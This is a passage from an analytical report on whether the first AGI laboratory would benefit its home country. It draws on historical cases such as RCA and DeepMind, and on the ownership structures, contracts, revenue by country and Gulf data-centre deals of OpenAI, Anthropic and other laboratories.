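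The US government had gained the power to keep foreigners from controlling the company but very little power to direct it. Even the power to block foreign control depended on favorable circumstances: the stations stood on American soil, the government had held them since the war, and an American firm made the best transmitter. A government that tried the same with a foreign-owned AI laboratory could seize the offices and data centres, but the owner might already have a copy of the model abroad.

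American ownership also did not keep the technology in the United States. According to the jacket of Sobel's book, RCA later licensed enough of it to Japanese firms to damage the whole American consumer electronics industry.

### DeepMind

DeepMind passed from British to foreign ownership in January 2014, when Google bought it for £400 million. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group, the British government made no formal statement, and Parliament's official record for that year mentions the company once, in a House of Lords debate months after the sale. DeepMind said it sold partly to get access to computing power. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) says the company got "a parent company that prints cash".

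DeepMind's founders tried to keep some control by contract. According to 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), a Chinese press account that relies on other outlets' reporting, they asked for an independent ethics board, a ban on military and surveillance uses, and considerable autonomy, and Google agreed to all of it. By that account, the ethics board met once. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating to become independent again, with a $5 billion exit plan and a board divided equally among DeepMind, Google's parent company Alphabet, and outsiders. Google refused because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses, and the talks ended in 2021.

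The ban on military use did not last either. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees had urged it to refuse, The Next Web reported. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, objected that Google "can't veto usage", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

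Management was the last part of DeepMind to leave London. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works in California and reports to Google's chief executive. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Kavukcuoglu had moved there within the previous year and taken oversight of Gemini with him.

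The profit from DeepMind is hard to trace. DeepMind's accounts (2024) show a £113 million profit for 2023 and a £175 million dividend. But DeepMind does research for other Google companies, so its profit depends on what Google chooses to pay it. The Bloomberg column *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (ThePrint, 2026) points out that Alphabet's market value has grown by about $4 trillion since the purchase. If DeepMind accounts for 1 percent of Alphabet's current value, it is worth about $44 billion, some eighty times what Google paid.

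Britain still kept well-paid jobs and a cluster of researchers. Without DeepMind, its share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers would have been 1.9 percent instead of 7.2 percent, according to a 2023 count cited by the AI Now Institute. British scientists, like those everywhere, can also use the protein structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold system for free. The laboratory might have achieved much less without Google's money, so not all of the $44 billion counts as a British loss. But if DeepMind had reached AGI in London in 2020, an American company would have owned the result and decided what to do with it, even though British residents had done much of the work.

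### Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers an explanation for why losing the radio market did the United States so little harm. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries overtake their rivals by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economy, wherever those technologies were invented. Such technologies, like electricity and the computer, have uses in most industries, keep improving and make many other inventions possible. He argues against the older view that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting its early profits.

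Diffusion of this kind takes decades. It depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a particular mine, factory or office, and so on broad technical education, common standards and close ties between universities and firms. Ding tests the idea on three periods:

- **Britain, about 1780 to 1840.** The older view credits cotton textiles. Ding credits the spread of iron machinery across many industries, and the mechanics who built and maintained it. France had excellent scientists but fewer such mechanics.
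- **The United States, about 1870 to 1914.** Germany led in chemicals, and European science was stronger. American firms went further in adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts, American colleges trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and the country overtook Britain.
- **Japan, about 1960 to 2000.** Japan came to dominate consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But the United States put computers to use more widely, helped by its lead in training software engineers, and Japan never overtook it.

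For AGI, the argument supports Kahl and Mitre's warning that a country could reach the frontier first and still lose the larger contest.

The outcomes in Ding's cases have other possible causes. The United States in 1900 had a huge domestic market, plentiful coal and iron, and mass immigration. Japan's growth slowed after 1990 following a property and stock market crash, while its population aged. Three cases are too few to separate these causes from diffusion. Economists also disagree about what counts as a general-purpose technology, as Nagler and colleagues acknowledge, and it is easier to recognise one afterwards.

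Invention and diffusion are also harder to separate than the argument implies. Teal and Shockley took what they knew about transistors to other American companies, so inventing the transistor at home helped it spread through American industry. The first AGI laboratory could benefit its home country in the same way, through employees who leave to start companies nearby.

The most important objection for AGI concerns speed. Ding's mechanism depends on training engineers, which is slow, but an AGI could do much of their work. Countries with weak technical education might then catch up quickly, or the leader might pull away before anyone else had adapted. Ding's theory is also about long-run economic power, so it is of little use for assessing a rival that has a decisive weapon for two years.

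### Whether states always take over

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that governments have taken authority over every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that changed the balance of state power, and will do the same with AI. If this is right, it matters little that a company reaches AGI first, because the state will soon be in charge.

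The transistor is a counterexample. It transformed weapons, yet the US government made its owner give the patents away. Radio is another, since Daniels wanted government ownership and did not get it. Washington did later license broadcasters and restrict exports of advanced chips, but counting any regulation as "authority" would make the claim true of almost every industry, and it would no longer imply that the state holds the technology's value.

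Grogan expects governments to gain control partly by running open-weight models, which no supplier can withdraw. That would secure a government's own use of AI but would not give the country a lead, because rivals could download the same models.

Nuclear weapons are the best case for the claim. Their development began with a private invention, when the physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934. He then assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In the United States, the Army took over bomb development in 1942. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of material that could fuel a bomb and barred patents on nuclear weapons, so no company kept the right to sell one.

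The US government paid for the development of the atomic bomb, chose the sites, imposed secrecy and was the only customer. It did not take the bomb from a company that had already built it. Private firms took part as contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and had no product of its own to lose. Bomb fuel was also scarce and required enormous plants, which made it fairly easy to control. Today's AI laboratories have private shareholders, paying customers and a product that fits on a set of hard drives. Proposals for a state-run AGI project would first have to deal with these differences.

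AT&T licensed the transistor to anyone who paid, while Bell Labs ran Sandia, one of the government's main nuclear weapons laboratories, as Watzinger and colleagues note. The company had wide freedom with the transistor, which it had financed itself, but none with the state-financed weapons. Who finances a technology at the start seems to matter at least as much as how powerful it is.

Even complete state control did not keep nuclear technology a monopoly for long. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors. British scientists had worked on the American project, but the 1946 act cut off Britain's access to the results, so it had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Britain's contribution gave it no lasting claim on the American technology, just as its contribution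 to DeepMind gave it no lasting claim on DeepMind's.

### Limits of a few chosen cases

One counterexample can refute a claim about what states always do, but a handful of cases cannot show how often states take control of private inventions, or how likely a state would be to take over an AGI laboratory. These cases are also famous, and famous cases tend to have dramatic endings. A fair sample would include inventions that governments once considered vital and then forgot about, but few people have written their histories.

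Both RCA and DeepMind came under American ownership, and the United States had the world's largest economy throughout. The two cases may therefore be better evidence about rich countries with deep capital markets than about inventions. For a smaller country with the first AGI laboratory, Britain's experience might be a better guide than America's.

Whether an invention counts as a national victory also depends on when one judges it. In 1973 the transistor looked like a Japanese victory, at least in the market for radios, but by 2000 it looked like an American one. DeepMind seemed much more British in 2020 than it does now.

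Finally, all these governments had time. AT&T held the transistor for more than four years before licensing it widely. The Navy needed almost seven months to turn American Marconi into RCA, even though the company cooperated and no law prevented it. If the first AGI is only seven months ahead of the second, a government that moved as fast as the Navy would take control just as the lead ran out.

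## Ownership records and contracts of the leading laboratories

In 1919 the US Navy helped transfer Marconi's American radio stations to American owners, then found that it could not make those owners do what it wanted. Ownership and control can also be separate at an AI laboratory. Shareholdings show which countries' residents would profit from a first AGI, but voting rights, charters and supply contracts often give other people the power to decide what happens to the system.

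### Who owns OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company called OpenAI Group. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. The Foundation received about 26 percent, but it alone appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*).

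OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. The round closed a month later with $122 billion in commitments, at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Smaller investors included the University of California's investment office, the Abu Dhabi state-backed fund MGX, and Temasek, which the government of Singapore owns. OpenAI named no US federal agency as an investor, so two foreign governments have a claim on its profits through their funds, while the US government's only claim is through tax.

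OpenAI did not publish every shareholder's stake, but a table claiming to show them spread online in April. Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* lists Microsoft at 26.79 percent, the Foundation at 25.8, SoftBank at 11.66, Amazon at 4.66 and Nvidia at 3.47. The VC Corner's version gives SoftBank 11.75 percent. Parameter thinks somebody compiled the table from public filings and private share sales, which would make it an outsider's estimate rather than a company record.

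The table is probably wrong about the two largest holders. Investors who put in $122 billion own 14.3 percent of a company worth $852 billion after the investment, so everyone else's stake shrinks by about a seventh. Microsoft's stake would fall from 27 percent to about 23 percent. To stay at 27 percent, Microsoft would have had to buy about $33 billion of the new shares, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied all but $12 billion of the round. Unless the October figure already allowed for shares not yet issued, whoever made the table seems to have multiplied old percentages by the new valuation.

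The table's figure for Amazon is better supported. According to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relies on the Financial Times, Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by July and owned roughly 5 percent of OpenAI. By early December, OpenAI had extended but not closed a round to raise another $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026). Closing the round would shrink existing stakes by less than 2 percent.

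### Microsoft's licence and the AGI clause

Microsoft has a contract that gives it rights to OpenAI's technology. Under the original terms, those rights did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built it, so a declaration could have cost Microsoft a great deal. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had defined AGI as a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. That definition measures commercial success and is a poor guide to when a country has gained a strategic advantage.

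Under the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The companies revised the terms again in April 2026, making most of the panel's work unnecessary (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
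| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever the technology does, up to a cap |
| Selling OpenAI's models through other clouds | Restricted until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Allowed |

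Under the October terms, verification of AGI would have ended Microsoft's "rights to research", but research did not include a model's architecture, its weights (the trained numbers that make it work) or the code for running and fine-tuning it. Microsoft would have lost access to the methods for making future systems but kept the finished AGI.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. According to Willison (2026), the companies still insisted in late February that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but two months later the payments no longer depended on either. The panel no longer affects the revenue share, but it might still decide when Microsoft's research rights end, since the companies did not mention it in April.

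If OpenAI reached AGI in the middle of 2028, Microsoft could keep using and selling the model for more than four years. This would help the United States, because a second American company would have the system if OpenAI failed or refused to work with the government. But it would also give Microsoft, which sells to customers worldwide, commercial reasons to spread the technology.

A contract between two American companies can affect their own government. Until October 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required it to get Microsoft's agreement before offering its API to American security agencies on another company's cloud. The two companies removed this restriction in a new deal that made an exception for national security customers.

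### Where $100 of OpenAI profit would go

OpenAI has no profit to divide yet. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned and lost nearly $7 billion, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2026 An Eye on OpenAI* (2026). The revenue share also goes to Microsoft whether or not OpenAI makes money, up to a limit that PitchBook puts at $38 billion. But suppose that in some later year OpenAI has $100 left after tax and after paying Microsoft. The following assumptions are enough to trace it:

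1. Every share has an equal claim on the profit. If OpenAI keeps the money instead of paying dividends, the shares gain the same amount in value.
2. The October stakes of Microsoft and the Foundation shrank by a seventh in the 2026 round.
3. Amazon owns 5 percent and Nvidia 3.5 percent, which is what $30 billion buys at the March valuation. SoftBank owns 11.7 percent, as in the leaked table.
4. Employees and all other investors own the remaining 34.4 percent, and 85 percent of that belongs to Americans. This is a guess.
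5. Foreign investors own a fifth of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, roughly their share of the American stock market as a whole. Americans own a fifth of SoftBank. These are guesses too.

| Owner | Share of the $100 | To the US, by the owner's home country | To the US, counting the owner's own shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $23.10 | $23.10 | $18.50 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $22.30 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
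| SoftBank | $11.70 | $0 | $2.30 |
| Amazon | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| Nvidia | $3.50 | $3.50 | $2.80 |
| Employees and other investors | $34.40 | $29.20 | $29.20 |
| Total | $100 | $83.10 | $79.10 |

Dividing the money by the owners' home countries gives Japan $11.70 and the rest of the world, including the Abu Dhabi and Singapore funds, $5.20. Dividing it by the final shareholders' home countries gives Japan about $9.40 and other countries $11.50. The second figure for Japan is slightly too low because some of Microsoft's foreign shareholders are Japanese.

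The American total does not depend much on the guesses. If foreigners owned 30 percent of the "other investors" group and 40 percent of the three listed American companies, the United States would still get about $68 of every $100 in after-tax profit. The federal government would also have taxed the profit before anyone divided it. At the full corporate rate of 21 percent, OpenAI would have to earn about $127 before tax to keep $100, and the Treasury would collect the other $27. OpenAI would probably pay less for some years because it could deduct past losses.

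So Americans would receive most of the profit. Their total share is close to the 80 percent home ownership assumed in the earlier example, where the home country received only $1.40 of every $100 in gains through share ownership.

The Foundation's $22.30 counts as American only because the Foundation is American. Its mission is to benefit humanity, so it could spend the money on malaria in Africa. It has spent very little so far. Its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Excluding the Foundation's share, Americans would get about $57 of the $100, and the most would go to the people who already own the most shares.

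### How Anthropic separates profit from votes

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock, none of which carries both a claim on the profit and control of the company (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

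| Class | Main holders | Claim on profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | At most 49.9 percent in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | None | 50.1 percent on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
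| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Limited matters only |

Public investors bought about 5 percent of Anthropic but got no practical control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that they generally cannot affect a vote "regardless of how they vote". The founders together own about 9 percent of the company. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of that. They could do so and still have 50.1 percent of the votes, because the Class F share's voting power does not depend on how much stock they own. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of Class A shareholders. The arrangement ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

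Amazon would own 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent, much more than the founders, but both would have almost no say in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) takes these figures from an amended filing that assumed a price of $74, so the final stakes may differ somewhat. Google's figure includes a further $10 billion purchase alongside the public offering. Anthropic also put about 5 percent of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund.

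The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its public purpose. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their most important power is electing a majority of its board. The four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. A fifth seat is empty. The trustees know the federal government well but do not represent it.

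The trust may also have less power than its board seats suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay. If he is right, the seven founders would have the final say over an Anthropic AGI, subject to the law, even if foreigners owned every share with a claim on profit.

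### What the cloud companies earn as suppliers

Amazon and Google stand to earn more from Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders, at least in the next few years. By early November, Anthropic had promised to spend minimum amounts with three cloud companies whether or not it used the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the terms:

| Cloud partner | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
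|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar it earned on compute and infrastructure. Its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent, according to a Bloomberg figure quoted by Mowshowitz. At that quarter's pace, this comes to about $7.5 billion a year. Amazon's 14.7 percent share would be $1.1 billion, a tenth of what Anthropic must pay Amazon for compute in an average year. Much of that payment covers Amazon's own costs for chips, buildings and electricity, so it is not comparable with profit. Still, a large part of the money goes to compute suppliers, and a shareholder register would not show those payments.

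The cloud companies also resell Anthropic's models. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through the marketplaces of these companies, which deducted fees before passing the money on. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once.

Because of these overlapping stakes, it matters less to America which American laboratory wins. Amazon owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google would profit from Anthropic's success as well as DeepMind's. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls such investments hedges on the technology companies' own AI work. The hedges work for the companies' shareholders, who include millions of Americans with pension funds, but they give the government no more control over the winner.

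### Google DeepMind and ByteDance

Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, so any profit goes to Alphabet's investors along with the profit from search and advertising. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Their position is similar to that of Anthropic's founders, but without a trust that elects most of the board. DeepMind's founders tried to secure some independence by contract and failed.

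ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok and the Doubao AI models, shows why ownership is a poor measure of national victory. In 2023, as American politicians debated banning TikTok, ByteDance said that global institutional investors owned about 60 percent of the company and that its founders and employees owned 20 percent each. The investors included the American firms Carlyle, General Atlantic and Susquehanna. But in 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund had bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave the fund the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

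If ByteDance built the first AGI and the 2023 ownership figures still held, foreign institutions would have a claim on up to 60% of the profit. Few people in Washington would call that an American victory. Most would expect Beijing to decide how the system was used, and they would probably be right, since the Chinese government can put strong pressure on companies without relying on share ownership. By the same reasoning, American ownership of OpenAI is not enough to make its AGI an American victory.

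### What the companies are trying to do

In these documents, the laboratories' most immediate motive is to pay for compute. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) put Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $68 billion. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that these bills are fixed, while customers can leave at any time.

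According to figures in Anthropic (2026), the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share offering, which raised another $79 billion before fees. It can therefore pay its bills for now, but it has to keep growing, and holding back a new model for one government's exclusive use would be expensive. A state that wanted a few months of exclusive access to an AGI might have to compensate the company for tens of billions of dollars in lost sales.

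Raising capital creates a similar pressure. OpenAI told investors in March that its revenue had reached $2 billion a month and that more compute would lead to better models, more users and more revenue. Investors who valued the company at $852 billion while it was losing money were betting on worldwide sales, and they have no reason to prefer an American customer to a German one who pays the same price.

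Both companies also say they have a purpose beyond profit. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that some investors might discount the stock for this reason. The duty is hard to enforce because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a minimum holding sue over the balance, so neither the US government nor the wider public can sue the directors under that provision.

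OpenAI's 2018 charter said that the organization's main duty was to humanity. It promised that if a safety-minded project that shared OpenAI's values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter did not require the other project to be American, so the promise is incompatible with a duty to win for the United States. OpenAI is now a very different organization with very different investors, and few people would expect it to keep the promise.

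The companies reply that their work serves national security. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Amodei has said he strongly supports using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. Anthropic lists national security among the fields in which its trustees should have expertise. There is no good reason to think this is all for show, and American agencies have gained useful tools from it. However, a company that sells to the Pentagon voluntarily can also set conditions or stop selling. None of these contracts, charters or share classes obliges a laboratory to put its home country first.

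The slowdown debate of September 2026 further weakens the view that the laboratories are simply national champions. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, were among those who backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. This was not disloyal, since they may well have thought a slower pace would make Americans safer too, but their priority differed from Trump's.

The leading laboratories' commercial position limits how far they can follow a government's wishes. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. By his account, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. The company is therefore pursuing the most likely route to a lasting lead for business reasons, whether or not any government wants it to.

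### Who has the model

A share in a laboratory gives its owner a financial claim but no copy of the model. An investor who owns 1 percent of OpenAI has no right to run its systems privately, whether the investor is in Abu Dhabi or Ohio. Microsoft has that right through its licence, not its shares. Nothing in the announced terms suggests that the licence would end before 2032 if Microsoft sold all of its OpenAI stock.

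A laboratory's model may be physically held by another company. OpenAI said in March that it used cloud services from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google. A cloud company that runs a model for customers usually has the weights on its machines, although encryption and contracts can prevent it from using them for itself. If one of those data centres is abroad, the government there could cut the power or seize the equipment, and the owners in California might be able to do little except switch off access and rely on the encryption.

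If OpenAI built the first AGI, the company could therefore have mostly American owners and a board controlled by a nonprofit. A second company could hold rights to the model for years, and several other companies could have copies on their servers. The US government would be in a strong position because nearly all of these organizations operate under its jurisdiction and it can legally make demands of them. That advantage would be almost the same if SoftBank owned twice as much of OpenAI.

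## Sales and usage data on who gets the products and how soon rivals match them

Americans would collect most of OpenAI's profit, but if AGI resembles earlier inventions, most of its value will go to users. The laboratories publish some figures on where their users and customers are, and the American share of users is very different from the American share of spending.

### Users and revenue by country

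India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, out of about 800 million worldwide, according to a figure from Altman in TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. Only the United States had more. By August the worldwide total had passed 1 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Parameter reports that Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from a panel of internet users, put the American share of ChatGPT's visitors at 18.0 percent in October. India had 10.4 percent, Brazil 5.8 and Japan 4.1. A web panel misses people who only use the phone app and businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software.

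OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages sent per person, using a sample of messages from individual accounts up to September 2026, so a small, rich country can rank above India even if it has far fewer users. The sample leaves out company accounts and the coding agent Codex, where much of the most valuable work probably happens.

Anthropic publishes a similar measure, which Anthropic defines as a ratio:

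usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population.

A country scores 1 if it uses Claude as much as expected for its population. In 2025 Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. By the June 2026 edition Australia ranked first, with a score above 6, according to Tarre (2026) in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*. Anthropic (2026) reported that India, despite its low use per person, was among the leaders in total use, along with the United States, Japan, Britain and South Korea. It also found that income per head explained much of the difference in adoption between countries.

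The index also misses a large part of Anthropic's business. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers conversations with Claude and API access that customers buy directly from Anthropic. But 47 percent of the company's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report on the draft prospectus.

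The United States accounts for a much larger share of revenue than of use. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the country, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives total revenue as $4.585 billion, so foreign customers paid roughly $1.5 billion.

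That share probably understates foreign use. Companies usually assign revenue to the country of the customer who pays, so if an American software firm builds Claude into a product and sells it in Germany, Anthropic's revenue from that firm counts as American. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If both were American and half of their own users were abroad, the foreign share of use would be about 45 percent instead of 33. The figure is also from 2025, and Anthropic has grown quickly since then. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is more revenue in an average month than in all of 2025.

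The earlier example of how a country gains from an invention guessed that home residents received 30 percent of the benefit to users, which gave the country about $31 of every $100. The country would get $19 if that guess were replaced with the American share of ChatGPT's visitors, 18 percent, and $67 if it were replaced with the American share of Anthropic's revenue, about 67 percent.

The American share of the benefit probably lies between the two figures. Revenue is a better guide to economic value than visits are, since a bank that pays millions for Claude presumably gets more from it than a student gets from ChatGPT's free plan. But revenue also reflects ability to pay, and it leaves out the student's benefit, which counts too. The two figures also come from different companies, one selling mainly to consumers and the other mainly to businesses. On present evidence, the United States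 gets more from American AI than any other country, but whether it gets more than the rest of the world combined depends on how one values the benefit to free users.

### American models on foreign soil

Most of the computing power behind American models is in the United States. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the country had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent, though its dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. The largest plans to move some of the American capacity abroad would put it in the Persian Gulf.

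In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42, an Emirati company chaired by the country's national security adviser, agreed to build the OpenAI site, which OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, also plans data centres that use American chips.

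The United Arab Emirates got several things in return for its money and electricity. OpenAI said the country would be the first to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic, and Singapore's GIC helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, according to Sacra.

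None of these publicly announced terms gives a Gulf government a copy of an American model's weights or a say in what the model may do. But G42's own chips would let it train models or run open-weight ones without an American laboratory's permission. In a dispute, the host government could also use its police, courts or control of the electricity grid to shut down the data centre, even if it could not use the model for its own purposes.

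Washington kept considerable power over the projects because the chips need export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. The department can refuse the next shipment if either company breaks the rules, but it has much less power over chips that have already arrived. Its control is therefore stronger while the campus is growing than after it is finished.

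If the laboratory that first reaches AGI uses a Gulf campus only to answer customers' questions, losing the campus would interrupt service in the region. If it needs the campus to train or improve the system, the Emirates would gain real bargaining power over an American company, and so over any American strategy that relied on that company.

### Customers the companies turn away

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese developers from connecting to its models. Anthropic went further in September 2025 by barring any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot buy Claude. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting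 off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

This policy fits the idea of a national champion better than most of what the companies do, since Anthropic gave up revenue for it and no law required the ownership test. But enforcement has been incomplete. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules supplied between 5 and 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). On total revenue of $33.2 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, probably much more than Anthropic gave up by excluding Chinese-controlled firms. The figure covers every kind of violation, so only part of it is evidence of Chinese access.

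Companies also limit access by capability. Sacra notes that Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.1 is generally available with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and is available only to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A foreign customer may therefore have the same underlying model as an American laboratory's trusted partners but be unable to use it for the work that matters most to a government. Sales figures by country combine both versions under Claude.

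### How soon rivals match a new model

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that Chinese AI models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The average is the same as the lead in the January-to-August example at the start. To measure the lag, the researchers combined many benchmarks into one index, using a statistical model to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is. This let them compare models that took different tests. They then looked up when an American model first reached a given score and when a Chinese model first matched it.

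In October 2025, Epoch AI used the same index to estimate that open-weight models were closer, trailing the best model of any kind by about three months on average. The two estimates probably differ partly because Meta, an American company, published some of the best open-weight models in the earlier years.

The best open-weight models are now Chinese and are still some months behind the leading closed ones. Moonshot, a Beijing laboratory, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on November 4. A month later it led the open-weight models in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). But not every Chinese company releases the weights of its best models. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing them, so how far open-weight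 models lag may start to differ again from how far China lags.

Benchmarks can make a rival look closer to the leader than it is. Developers know which tests outsiders will run and can train for them, and a model that matches the leading one on exam questions may still fail more often on a long, unfamiliar job. But many buyers do not need the leading model. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by text processed in one week of August 2026, while Anthropic's far more expensive Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth.

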